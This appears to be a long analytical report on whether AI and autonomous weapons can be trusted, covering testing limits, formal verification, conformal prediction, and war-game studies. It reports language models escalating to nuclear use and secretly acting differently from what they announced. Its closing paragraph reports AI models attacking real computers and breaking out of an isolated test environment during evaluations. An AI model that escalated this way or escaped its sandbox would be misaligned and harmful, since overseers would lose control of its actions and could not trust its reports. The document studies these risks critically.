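Suppose the computer never fails in simulation, but one real alert in a thousand is of a kind the simulator doesn't include, and the computer gets a tenth of those wrong. The real failure rate is then one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the limit. Simulating another trillion alerts would not change that rate. The rising moon in 1960 and sunlit clouds in 1983 both caused alerts of this kind.

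Even a carefully built simulator can differ from the hardware it represents. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm designed to catch debris in space. Its developers wrote 20 requirements, including where to grip an object and how hard. Some appeared to hold in simulation, but the physical test arm could not fully meet them. The developers discovered this by comparing the simulation with a physical arm, but nobody has a comparable test for a nuclear crisis.

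### Starting with a few

Staged deployment means using a system on a small scale and expanding its use as long as the results are good. This is somewhat circular because, as *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains, developers would like to remove some uncertainty before large-scale use, but only large-scale use can remove it.

The solution is to try to prove less at each stage. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculated how much further operation a safe record can justify. If engineers are initially about 92% confident that a vehicle's design has no dangerous faults, then after a period without an accident they can be 95% confident of avoiding one for about five times as much further operation. Two safe months would thus justify about ten more with the same number of vehicles.

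A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, one safe year justifies only about another year and a half. When production increases, that period shortens for a while, and managers can keep it from shortening too much by expanding in steps.

A navy could do something similar with a defensive gun, letting it fire automatically in empty waters before trying busier ones. The method is much less useful where one failure is intolerable, because engineers who need higher confidence at the end must also have higher confidence at the start. To be 99% confident of the same fivefold extension, they would have to start at 98%. For nuclear weapons, even 99% is far too low, and no first stage is harmless, since a single missile launched by mistake could start a war.

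### Agents that change between tests

Testing assumes that the system stays the same from one test to the next, which is less true of the newest military systems. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools and often a memory of earlier work. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether current methods could test such systems rigorously.

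A review of 240 documented testing practices found eight assumptions that are less reliable for AI agents. For example, testers assume that they can describe the possible inputs, but an agent chooses which sources to consult. They assume that results remain valid until someone changes the system, but an agent with a memory may behave differently a week later. They also assume that tests of separate parts show something about how the whole system behaves, but agents can produce new behaviour when they work together.

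Under the zero-failure rule, such changes could severely limit the reliability that testers can demonstrate. If testers run 3,000 trials a week without a failure, after one week they can support a claim that the system fails at most once in 1,000 trials. If the system stays the same, they can support one in 50,000 after a year. But if the agent's memory changes so much every week that earlier results no longer apply, they will never get beyond one in 1,000. Long tasks add to the problem, because an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, will complete 20 steps without an error only 82% of the time.

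Richard and colleagues do not think the available evidence can support a broad claim that such a system is safe, so they propose ten narrower claims. For example, a developer might define a limited mission and show that the agent stays within it, or measure how much the agent's behaviour varies when it repeats a task. Testers would judge the whole sequence of actions, not just the final answer, and software would enforce some limits while the agent ran. Test results would have an expiry date, and commanders would expand the system's use in stages, reconsidering the decision as new evidence arrived.

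This is a sensible programme, but several of the claims depend on methods that are not yet mature. Where nobody can produce the evidence, the proposal is to make a named person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty, which does not by itself reduce the risk. Richard and colleagues also leave open whether people can supervise these agents effectively. This is a large gap because Agent Network presents options to commanders, and the value of their approval depends on whether they can spot a bad option.

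### Making tests count for more

The most useful advance would be a way to measure *u*, the share of real alerts that a simulator could not produce. Engineers could finish a simulator, record the next several thousand real alerts, and check whether it could have produced each one. If it could have produced all 5,000 alerts from a 50-year period, the zero-failure rule would put *u* below 0.06% with 95% confidence. To stay within one error in a billion alerts overall, the computer could then get no more than about one in 600,000 of the alerts that the simulator could not produce wrong. It would have to recognise almost every such alert as unfamiliar and decline to launch, and engineers would need separate evidence that it could.

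Fifty years is a long time to wait, so states would gain a lot from sharing old records of false alarms. Useful records would include the raw sensor data, the system's decision, what actually happened, and the type of error. Engineers could replay these records through new software, but for a fair test they would have to keep some of them from its developers.

Simulators should predict failures as well as successes. Before a trial at sea, for example, engineers could use one to predict how often a gun's computer would misjudge contacts in rain, in heavy traffic or under jamming. If the predictions were accurate in conditions the engineers had not used to build the simulator, its results for other new conditions would deserve more weight. This check is feasible for a gun because its computer makes mistakes often enough for a trial to measure their rate.

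A better measure of similarity between versions of a system, or between places, would let developers use more old evidence. In Zhao and colleagues' example, raising confidence from 80% to 99% that a new city was no more dangerous reduced the driving needed by about 150 million miles. To justify that confidence, weapons developers would need to show which changes affect the computer's errors.

An enemy's behaviour is harder to sample. Armed forces can pay independent teams to deceive a system, give them the information a spy might obtain, and record how long they take to find each new trick. If skilled teams took longer and longer, that would be some evidence that an enemy would struggle too. But it would not establish a failure rate, because an enemy might have more time, better information or an idea none of the teams had.

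## What can mathematical proof guarantee?

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program or model meets its specification under stated assumptions. It aims to cover every case, while tests cover only the cases that someone tries. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) also contrasts it with simulation, which explores only some of the things a system might do.

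### A firing interlock

Suppose a ship's gun has an interlock, a simple program that decides whether the gun may fire. The interlock is always in one of three states: Safe, Armed or Firing. Many times a second it reads three yes-or-no inputs: whether an officer has just turned a key, whether a receiver reports the identification signal of a friendly aircraft, and whether the radar reports a missile. It starts in Safe and applies the first of these rules that fits:

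1. If the receiver reports a friendly aircraft, go to Safe.
2. If the state is Safe and an officer turns the key, go to Armed.
3. If the state is Armed and the radar reports a missile, go to Firing.
4. If the state is Firing and the radar reports no missile, go to Armed.
5. Otherwise, stay in the same state.

The specification is that after a report of a friendly aircraft, the gun must not fire until an officer has turned the key again. Trying every sequence of inputs is hopeless. Each reading has eight possible combinations, so a thousand readings can form about 10⁹⁰³ sequences. The proof needs only 24 cases, one for each combination of state and inputs. It uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false:

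- whenever the interlock is Armed or Firing, an officer has turned the key since the last report of a friendly aircraft.

The invariant is true at the start because the interlock is in Safe. Suppose it is true before some reading. In 12 of the 24 cases, the receiver reports a friendly aircraft and the interlock goes to Safe, where the invariant cannot be false. In two cases, the interlock stays in Safe because nobody turns the key. In two more, an officer turns the key and the interlock moves from Safe to Armed, as the invariant allows. In the other eight, the interlock was already Armed or Firing, so by assumption an officer had turned the key, and the receiver has not reported a friendly aircraft since. No reading can make the invariant false, so the gun cannot reach the forbidden state however long it runs.

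If the program had a mistake, one of the cases would fail. Suppose a programmer had applied rule 1 only while the gun was firing. A report of a friendly aircraft would leave an armed gun armed, and the gun would fire at the next report of a missile. A verification tool could show the programmer the three readings that lead to this error: key, aircraft, missile.

The gun can follow the correct rules and still shoot down a friendly fighter. If the fighter's identification equipment breaks, the receiver reports nothing, much as a Patriot battery received no reply from the British Tornado in 2003. If the radar also mistakes the fighter for a missile, the armed gun fires. Every step of the proof is still valid, because the proof was only about the receiver's reports. To conclude that the gun will spare friendly aircraft, engineers also need the premise that the receiver reports every one of them.

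They have to test that premise by counting how often the receiver misses a friendly aircraft. The proof still helps, because a receiver is easier to test than a whole gun, and nobody has to worry about strange sequences of inputs to the interlock. But if a nuclear launch computer is allowed only one error in a billion alerts, its proof would need premises that are almost never wrong, and these would be as hard to test as the computer itself.

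A gun that never fired would also satisfy this specification. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which forbid bad events, from liveness properties, which require good ones. A liveness property is easy to prove here. Once an officer has turned the key, the gun fires at the next report of a missile unless the receiver reports a friendly aircraft. An enemy missile that imitated a friendly signal would therefore keep the gun in Safe.

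Real controllers can be almost as simple. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one for a robot that patrols a nuclear store. It slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. Past either threshold, it ignores the operator's commands because they might be unsafe. One of their tools also calculates the probability of each outcome, so formal verification can produce a failure rate, but that rate depends on the probabilities engineers put into the model.

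### From 500 lines to 123 libraries

When Parnas wrote in 1985, the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. The best-known advance came in 2009 with seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the central program that controls a computer's memory and decides which other programs may run. According to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and is itself 200,000 lines long. It took about 20 person-years, including new research and tools. The proof shows that the C code does what a more abstract description of the kernel requires. Early use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in the code, and work on the proof uncovered another 144.

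seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what engineers still have to trust. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code for one type of processor, 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. If a cosmic ray flips a bit, the proof no longer applies.

Keeping a proof up to date also took a lot of work. One change affected less than 5% of seL4's code but took about a person-year to verify again. That would be a serious problem for a weapon whose software has to change whenever an enemy fields a new missile.

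AI has greatly reduced the work that verification requires. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, two computer scientists at MIT, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. They still designed the plan and many of the intermediate specifications themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). In the largest project so far, Anthropic and a company called Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), and Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

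| | seL4 | xv6 | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2009 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Verified code | 7,500 lines | 6,657 lines | 239 test programs from 123 libraries |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million | 180 million |
| Time | About 20 person-years | 102 days | A few weeks |
| Main property | The code matches an abstract description | The kernel keeps its invariants and prints only permitted output | The program does not crash |

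The properties in the last column are much narrower than "the library is correct". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for any input under 64 megabytes, each test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The proofs cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, and they assume a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries, and in some cases Claude had to fix a bug before it could prove anything.

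Within those limits, the proofs cover every possible input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that ordinary testing had missed.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a program that uses the standard Linux C library and runs on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Even starting such a program is complicated. The x86 routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, whereas a simpler library's RISC-V version has 14 instructions and four jumps. The proof covers every run from start to finish, but it assumes one specific processor and allows the program to crash while starting up. Allowing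 such crashes would be unacceptable in a missile defence system, where a computer might have to restart during a battle.

Parnas also distrusted long proofs that nobody except their author would read. Nobody reads 180 million lines either, but a small program called a proof checker examines every step, so length alone no longer makes a proof untrustworthy. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it does not matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, helped Claude produce a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines.

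Another of Parnas's objections no longer fully holds. Proof methods in 1985 worked best for programs that did one thing at a time, but the xv6 proof covers eight processors sharing memory and allows for a power failure at any moment. The proof still assumes that the processors work correctly, however, and a missile can do more to a computer than cut its power.

The size of missile-defence software may no longer prevent us from proving it correct. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of the kernel. At that ratio, the ten million lines of code that planners expected for the Strategic Defense Initiative would need 2.4 billion lines of proof, only about 13 times as many as Anthropic and Theorem produced. The true figure could be much higher, because the parts of one huge program interact, while separate libraries can have separate proofs. Still, it would be unwise to argue against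 computer control on the grounds that proofs cannot grow that large.

### What the proofs left out

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a program that compresses files. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes having another AI agent attack the program with more than 105 million malformed or unusual inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code.

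It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could be labeled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program would crash trying to reserve enough memory. The other was in the runtime of Lean, the language in which the agents had written both the program and its proofs. When the program requested an enormous block of memory, an addition overflowed and the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes. As with the broken identification equipment, the program was unsafe even though the theorem was true.

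The theorem would also be true of two programs that copied their input without compressing it. Further theorems can exclude that, but someone has to think of them. General properties such as "does not crash" are easier because they apply to almost any program. Anthropic and Theorem took their properties from tests that programmers had already written. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* reports that 11,970 automatically generated checks on a widely used body of code passed for certain kinds of undefined behaviour, which include many memory errors, but that only 989 functions were verified against a contract stating what the function should do.

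Some programs have good specifications. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, meets the published standard for its file format. That standard defines what counts as correct because people invented the format, whereas no comparable document defines what counts as a hostile aircraft.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and models. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company and so have a commercial interest in this view, but the bugs in lean-zip support it. The label "formally verified" can therefore mislead, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) complains that people use it to mean very different things. A navy buying a "verified" gun would need to see the theorem and every assumption behind it.

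### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is harder to verify than an interlock because its behavior depends on thousands or billions of numbers set by training. According to Farrell and colleagues, systems with explicit rules are often easier to understand and verify, while learned systems work better on large problems. Verifiers usually choose a region of inputs and try to prove that the network's output stays within a limit for every input in that region.

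Take a tiny network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, which are measurements of a radar contact. The weights here are chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

- *h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*)
- score = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The gun fires if the score exceeds 0.3. Engineers have a record of a harmless contact with *a* = *b* = 0.5, and want to prove that the gun would also not fire at any contact whose measurements are within 0.1 of those. Both measurements then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so their difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Each of *h*₁ and *h*₂ is at most 0.2, so the score is at most 0.4. This bound is too loose to prove that the gun won't fire, because it is above the 0.3 threshold.

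Splitting the problem into two cases gives a better answer. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, *h*₂ is zero, and if *b* is larger, *h*₁ is zero. The score is at most 0.2 in both cases, so the gun does not fire on any contact in the region, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

A large network has too many possible splits to check one by one. If 300 units can each be on or off, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification tools succeed by calculating tighter bounds, which let them rule out most combinations without examining them.

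The classic test case was ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had compressed a table of more than two gigabytes into 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, most of the networks they checked will never advise that the way is clear. For some other properties, they found inputs for which a network gave the wrong advice. The proofs treated numbers as exact, but computers round them. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard later showed that rounding errors can make a network misclassify an image even after a verifier has declared it safe.

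Tools have since become much more powerful. Eight teams entered the 2025 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, whose problems included image classifiers, controllers and small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. The competition has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers learned in training, although some of the problems using it allowed only a few pixels to vary. Its transformers have had well under a million parameters, compared with hundreds of billions or more in leading language models. Researchers have also used these methods on real machines. Farrell and colleagues describe how engineers working on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables verified the networks that interpret its sonar images and parts of the surrounding control system.

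The main problem with using these proofs for weapons, which verifying larger networks would not solve, is that nobody can write "a picture of a civilian" as limits on pixels. Engineers can write "straight ahead and approaching" as limits on the inputs to ACAS Xu because it receives five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. For pictures, verifiers usually prove instead that small changes to one recorded picture will not change the answer, which guarantees little about a different picture of a different civilian. In the tiny network, the gun would fire at a harmless contact with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, because the contact would get a score of 0.4.

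### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from programs to an AI system's effects on the world. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out this programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what its authors are uncertain about;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
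- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or that it does so with at least some stated probability.

For the ship's gun, the world model would have to include broken identification equipment. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in a thousand has this fault, and that the radar mistakes one in a thousand for a missile. If the two errors are independent, a verifier could prove that an armed gun fires at no more than one friendly aircraft in a million. This is better than the original proof because the assumption is now explicit. But if battle damage can both disable the equipment and make an aircraft fly like a missile, the errors are not independent and the figure is wrong.

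Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that mathematical proof will not provide strong guarantees about the physical world. Proofs give certainty only about symbols, and the most worrying dangers involve things like human bodies and societies, which scientists cannot model or measure in nearly enough detail. He added that a proof about a machine is useful only if people keep inspecting the machine, since someone might have altered it.

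Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They do not require a complete model of the world. A model can cover just one task, and it can be deliberately cautious and allow for many possibilities. If observations contradict the model during use, the system can hand over to a simpler backup. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had suggested in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that hardware could detect tampering and erase the secret keys it needs to operate.

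These replies work well for systems like power grids, where engineers understand the physics and operators can often fall back on a safe mode. They are less convincing for weapons. A model that allows for every possible enemy trick may never permit the gun to fire, but if it leaves some out, the enemy can look for them. Observations that contradict the model may also arrive too late.

The largest public effort to build such tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The original plan was to build the mathematical tools, train AI to use them, and try the results in areas such as energy and transport. In late 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated laboratory for the machine-learning part and concentrated on the tools. Commercial models were by then improving so quickly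 at mathematics that a separate effort made less sense. The change fits the evidence from software, where there is now a greater shortage of good specifications than of AI-written proofs.

### Defining "hostile", "civilian" and "under attack"

A weapon's specification would need to define words that soldiers and lawyers use without a formal definition. Simple attempts to define these words by what sensors can measure tend to include some cases that the words don't cover and miss some that they do.

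| Word | Possible rule | Would wrongly attack | Would wrongly hold fire against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft | Sends no friendly signal and is approaching | The Tornado in 2003 | An enemy that copies the signal |
| Civilian | Carries no weapon | A shepherd with a rifle | A soldier directing artillery by radio |
| Under attack | Satellites and radars both report missiles | A country blamed for simulated data that reached both | A country that smuggled in a bomb by ship |
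| Under attack | Nuclear explosions on home territory | A country blamed for an accident with one's own warhead | An attacker whose missiles have not yet landed |

Longer rules would handle these particular cases, but "civilian" is harder to specify. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians roughly as anyone outside the armed forces, and protects them except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross treats a civilian driving ammunition to a firing position at the front as taking a direct part, but not one driving it from a factory to a port. The two trucks could look identical and differ only in where they are going and why, and lawyers still disagree about where direct participation begins.

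Whether a state is "under attack" depends on who caused an event and whether they meant to. Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, avoided part of this problem by checking for nuclear explosions and for broken links to the military command. Those conditions are much easier to specify than an attack, and they exclude false alarms from sunlight or the moon. They also appear later, so a state that insists on launch on warning cannot use them.

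A designer might use a trained model to identify civilians, then prove that the gun never fires at anyone the model labels a civilian. The proof would be sound, but every difficult case would depend on whether the model labelled the person correctly. An AI model could also draft the specification, as Dalrymple and colleagues expect, but people would have to notice what was missing from it.

A better argument for delegation is that a weapon does not always need these definitions. Engineers can specify that a ship's gun fires only inside a certain area, only while a key is turned, and only at objects flying towards the ship below 50 metres and faster than 200 metres a second. No airliner or fishing boat behaves like that. A friendly fighter might, so the rule is imperfect, but it protects most civilians without having to define "civilian". This works because anti-ship missiles move so differently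 from civilian traffic. There is no equally good rule for a munition that searches for and attacks trucks, or for a nuclear launch computer that must be able to launch before the first explosion.

### Better specifications and models

Researchers could make omissions easier to find by having separate groups write specifications for the same weapon. They could use a verification tool to search for situations in which one group's rules permit firing and another's forbid it, then show those situations to officers and lawyers. For the interlock, the search might find a case in which the gun is armed, a missile has been reported and an aircraft's signal is broken. This method would miss anything that all the groups forgot, so the groups should have different backgrounds as well as different employers. Researchers could also check the rules against past incidents, such as those involving the rising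 moon and the Tornado.

Specifications also need to cover both kinds of error, acting wrongly and failing to act. The xv6 proof covers only safety properties, which a kernel that froze and printed nothing would also satisfy. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore ran the kernel to check that it produces output. That check is good enough for a teaching kernel, but a retaliatory system that deters only if it works would need a proof that it acts in time, even with parts of its network destroyed.

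A world model needs a record of successful predictions before anyone relies on a proof that uses it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error even in the standard mathematical model of RISC-V processors, though people designed those processors to follow written rules. A model of weather, radar clutter and pilots' behaviour is bound to contain more errors. Sea trials could measure those errors, as they could a simulator's, and engineers could then include them in the proof as an uncertainty. The proof would also need an estimate of how often real events fall outside the model. A few years of careful trials might supply both figures for a gun in open water. Nuclear crises have hardly ever happened, and no one has proposed a convincing way to validate a model of them.

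## Can a trained model be trusted in situations nobody tested?

Nobody writes out a trained model's rules, so people can't read them as they can the five rules of a gun's interlock. Its developers collect examples, choose a way to score the model's answers, and run a program that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the scores are good. The examples and the scoring method are the closest thing to a specification, and many different rules can fit them equally well. If every missile in the examples flew low and every harmless contact flew high, a model could get a perfect score by recognising either missiles or low altitude. Testing it on more examples of the same kind would not show which it had learned.

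Developers cannot tell how a model will behave in untested situations by reading the numbers inside it either. As Richard and colleagues point out, nobody can yet interpret the inner workings of the most advanced models, so testers mostly choose some inputs and watch what happens. For this to work, the situations they try must represent the ones they leave out, though they don't have to list every possible behaviour.

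### Confident mistakes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a model and the data it meets in use. It is dangerous partly because the model may give no sign of it. Suppose developers train a simple model to tell missiles from harmless aircraft by speed alone. In their examples, harmless aircraft fly at about 250 metres a second and missiles at about 300. Training produces this rule for a contact with speed *v*:

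- probability of a missile = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = (*v* − 275) ÷ 10

The rule gives a typical harmless aircraft a 7.6% probability of being a missile, and a typical missile 92.4%. It gives a friendly fighter flying at 400 metres a second 99.9996%, even though none of the examples flew at anything like that speed, because it measures how far a contact is from the dividing line, not how closely it resembles the examples. If a cautious navy let the gun fire only above 99%, the gun would fire at the fighter but not at a typical missile.

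Larger models use many more measurements, but they can go wrong in the same way. For nuclear decisions, the most important shift is from peace to crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that developers have little data from nuclear crises and would have to train a system on other crises, which would make it more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.

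### A guarantee and its condition

Conformal prediction is a method for attaching a guarantee to a model's answers without knowing how the model works. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of possible answers, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states the guarantee as follows:

- probability that the set contains the true answer ≥ 1 − α

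Here α is the error rate the user is willing to accept. The method needs some examples the developers did not use for training. Suppose a navy has nine such radar contacts and accepts an α of 20%. For each contact, engineers calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true answer, so a high score means the model did badly. From lowest to highest, the scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.80.

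The engineers take the eighth score, 0.60, because nine plus one is ten, and 80% of ten is eight. For every new contact, the set includes each answer that scores 0.60 or less, meaning each answer the model gives a probability of at least 40%. If the model gives "missile" 90% and "harmless" 10%, the set contains only "missile", and the gun may fire. If the model gives them 55% and 45%, the set contains both, and an officer has to decide.

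The guarantee holds because the new contact's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores, as *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains in more general terms. The set leaves out the true answer only if the new score ranks ninth or tenth, which happens 20% of the time. This holds for any model, although a bad model will often produce sets that contain every answer. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that the method also makes no assumption about how the data are distributed.

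It does assume that the old and new contacts are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. Suppose an enemy introduces a slower missile, and the model gives it only a 5% chance of being a missile. The true answer now scores 0.95, so the set contains only "harmless". If half the contacts in a battle are of this type and the rest are like the old ones, the set contains the true answer only 40% of the time:

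- 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4

The model's output would not reveal that conditions had changed. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard assumption excludes many shifts that occur in practice. Statisticians can sometimes repair the guarantee by giving some old examples more weight, but they need to know how conditions have changed. A navy might know this when it moves a ship to busier waters, but not when an enemy has kept a missile secret.

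Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across cases. If 95 of every 100 contacts are harmless, a model that calls everything harmless is right 95% of the time and never detects a missile. Engineers can calibrate missiles and harmless contacts separately if they have enough examples of each, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that giving every situation its own guarantee is impossible in general without further assumptions. Very small error rates also require many examples. With nine, the lowest useful α is 10%, and an α of one in a billion would take about a billion real alerts. The method is still worth using on a ship's gun in familiar waters, because it refers doubtful cases to the officer.

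### Getting it right every time

A model can also fail on a situation almost identical to one it has just handled correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four, and those within a family differed slightly in wording or layout. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly on every one of four attempts.

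The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest share of families with all 16 right, at 92.4%, and the worst of the 18 models had 18.6%.

GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes had been random, it would have got 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did much better than that because it usually failed on the same questions every time. Repeating a question and taking the most common answer would therefore correct very few of its mistakes, though this would help more with less consistent models.

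Adding a model from another company might not help much either. In one family of questions about positions in space, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. That version led to 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three versions combined. This is a common-cause failure across competing companies, much like the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in programs written by different people.

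About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Giving one model more time to reason raised its consistency by 42 percentage points on mathematical questions but by only 3 on visual ones. People, by contrast, did best on pictures and worst on logic. A supervising officer would therefore be wrong to assume that a picture that looks easy to a person is also easy for the computer.

These figures are not failure rates for weapons, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, and a specialised missile detector might do far better on its own task. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is worse than the best models, and nobody measured whether they would be right 16 times in a row. The models are improving quickly, but a weapon's developer still cannot assume that a model that succeeds with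 one picture of a truck will also succeed when the same truck is half hidden behind a wall.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Stanford HAI (2024) reported that in an early war game, all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive and that changes to the scenario strongly affected their choices.

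In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three newer models played 21 nuclear crises against each other or against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what they intended to do, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. According to King's College London, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

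Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one. In the other two, the game's accident rule replaced the model's choice with a more extreme one. Because the rule could only escalate, the totals somewhat overstate how aggressive the models' own decisions were.

The most useful result for judging computer control is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have concluded that it was restrained. Payne could not completely separate the effect of the deadline from the other details of those scenarios, but the cause hardly matters to a tester, because either way a change that nobody had thought important made a cautious player very dangerous.

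Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide evidence about language models and not about how people behave in crises. They plausibly attribute the escalation to the models' training on writing about nuclear strategy, which contains many threats but much less about accepting defeat, and on official statements that exaggerate a state's willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on appearing willing. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* adds that abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. Both criticisms are good reasons not to use the games to predict a war between human leaders. They are weaker objections to using the games to decide whether to trust a model, because that decision requires evidence about the model.

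A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had less dramatic results. It used 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

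All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models were set to answer with some randomness, and a lower setting would make their answers more repeatable. But more consistent answers would not necessarily mean less nuclear use. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

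The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, because countries have different forces and policies. A difference between languages is harder to defend. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

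It may be fairly easy to make such models less aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) controlled one small model's escalation in a war game by changing its instructions and its randomness setting. This is encouraging for anyone using models in exercises, but it is also evidence that a model's behavior can depend heavily on a few words in its instructions. None of these studies measured a false activation rate, because the scenarios had no agreed correct answers and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. They do show that an officer who asks a model the same question twice may get different recommendations.

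### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

In 2026, several AI models attacked real computers during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases and also mentioned that OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case and examined the models' reasoning.

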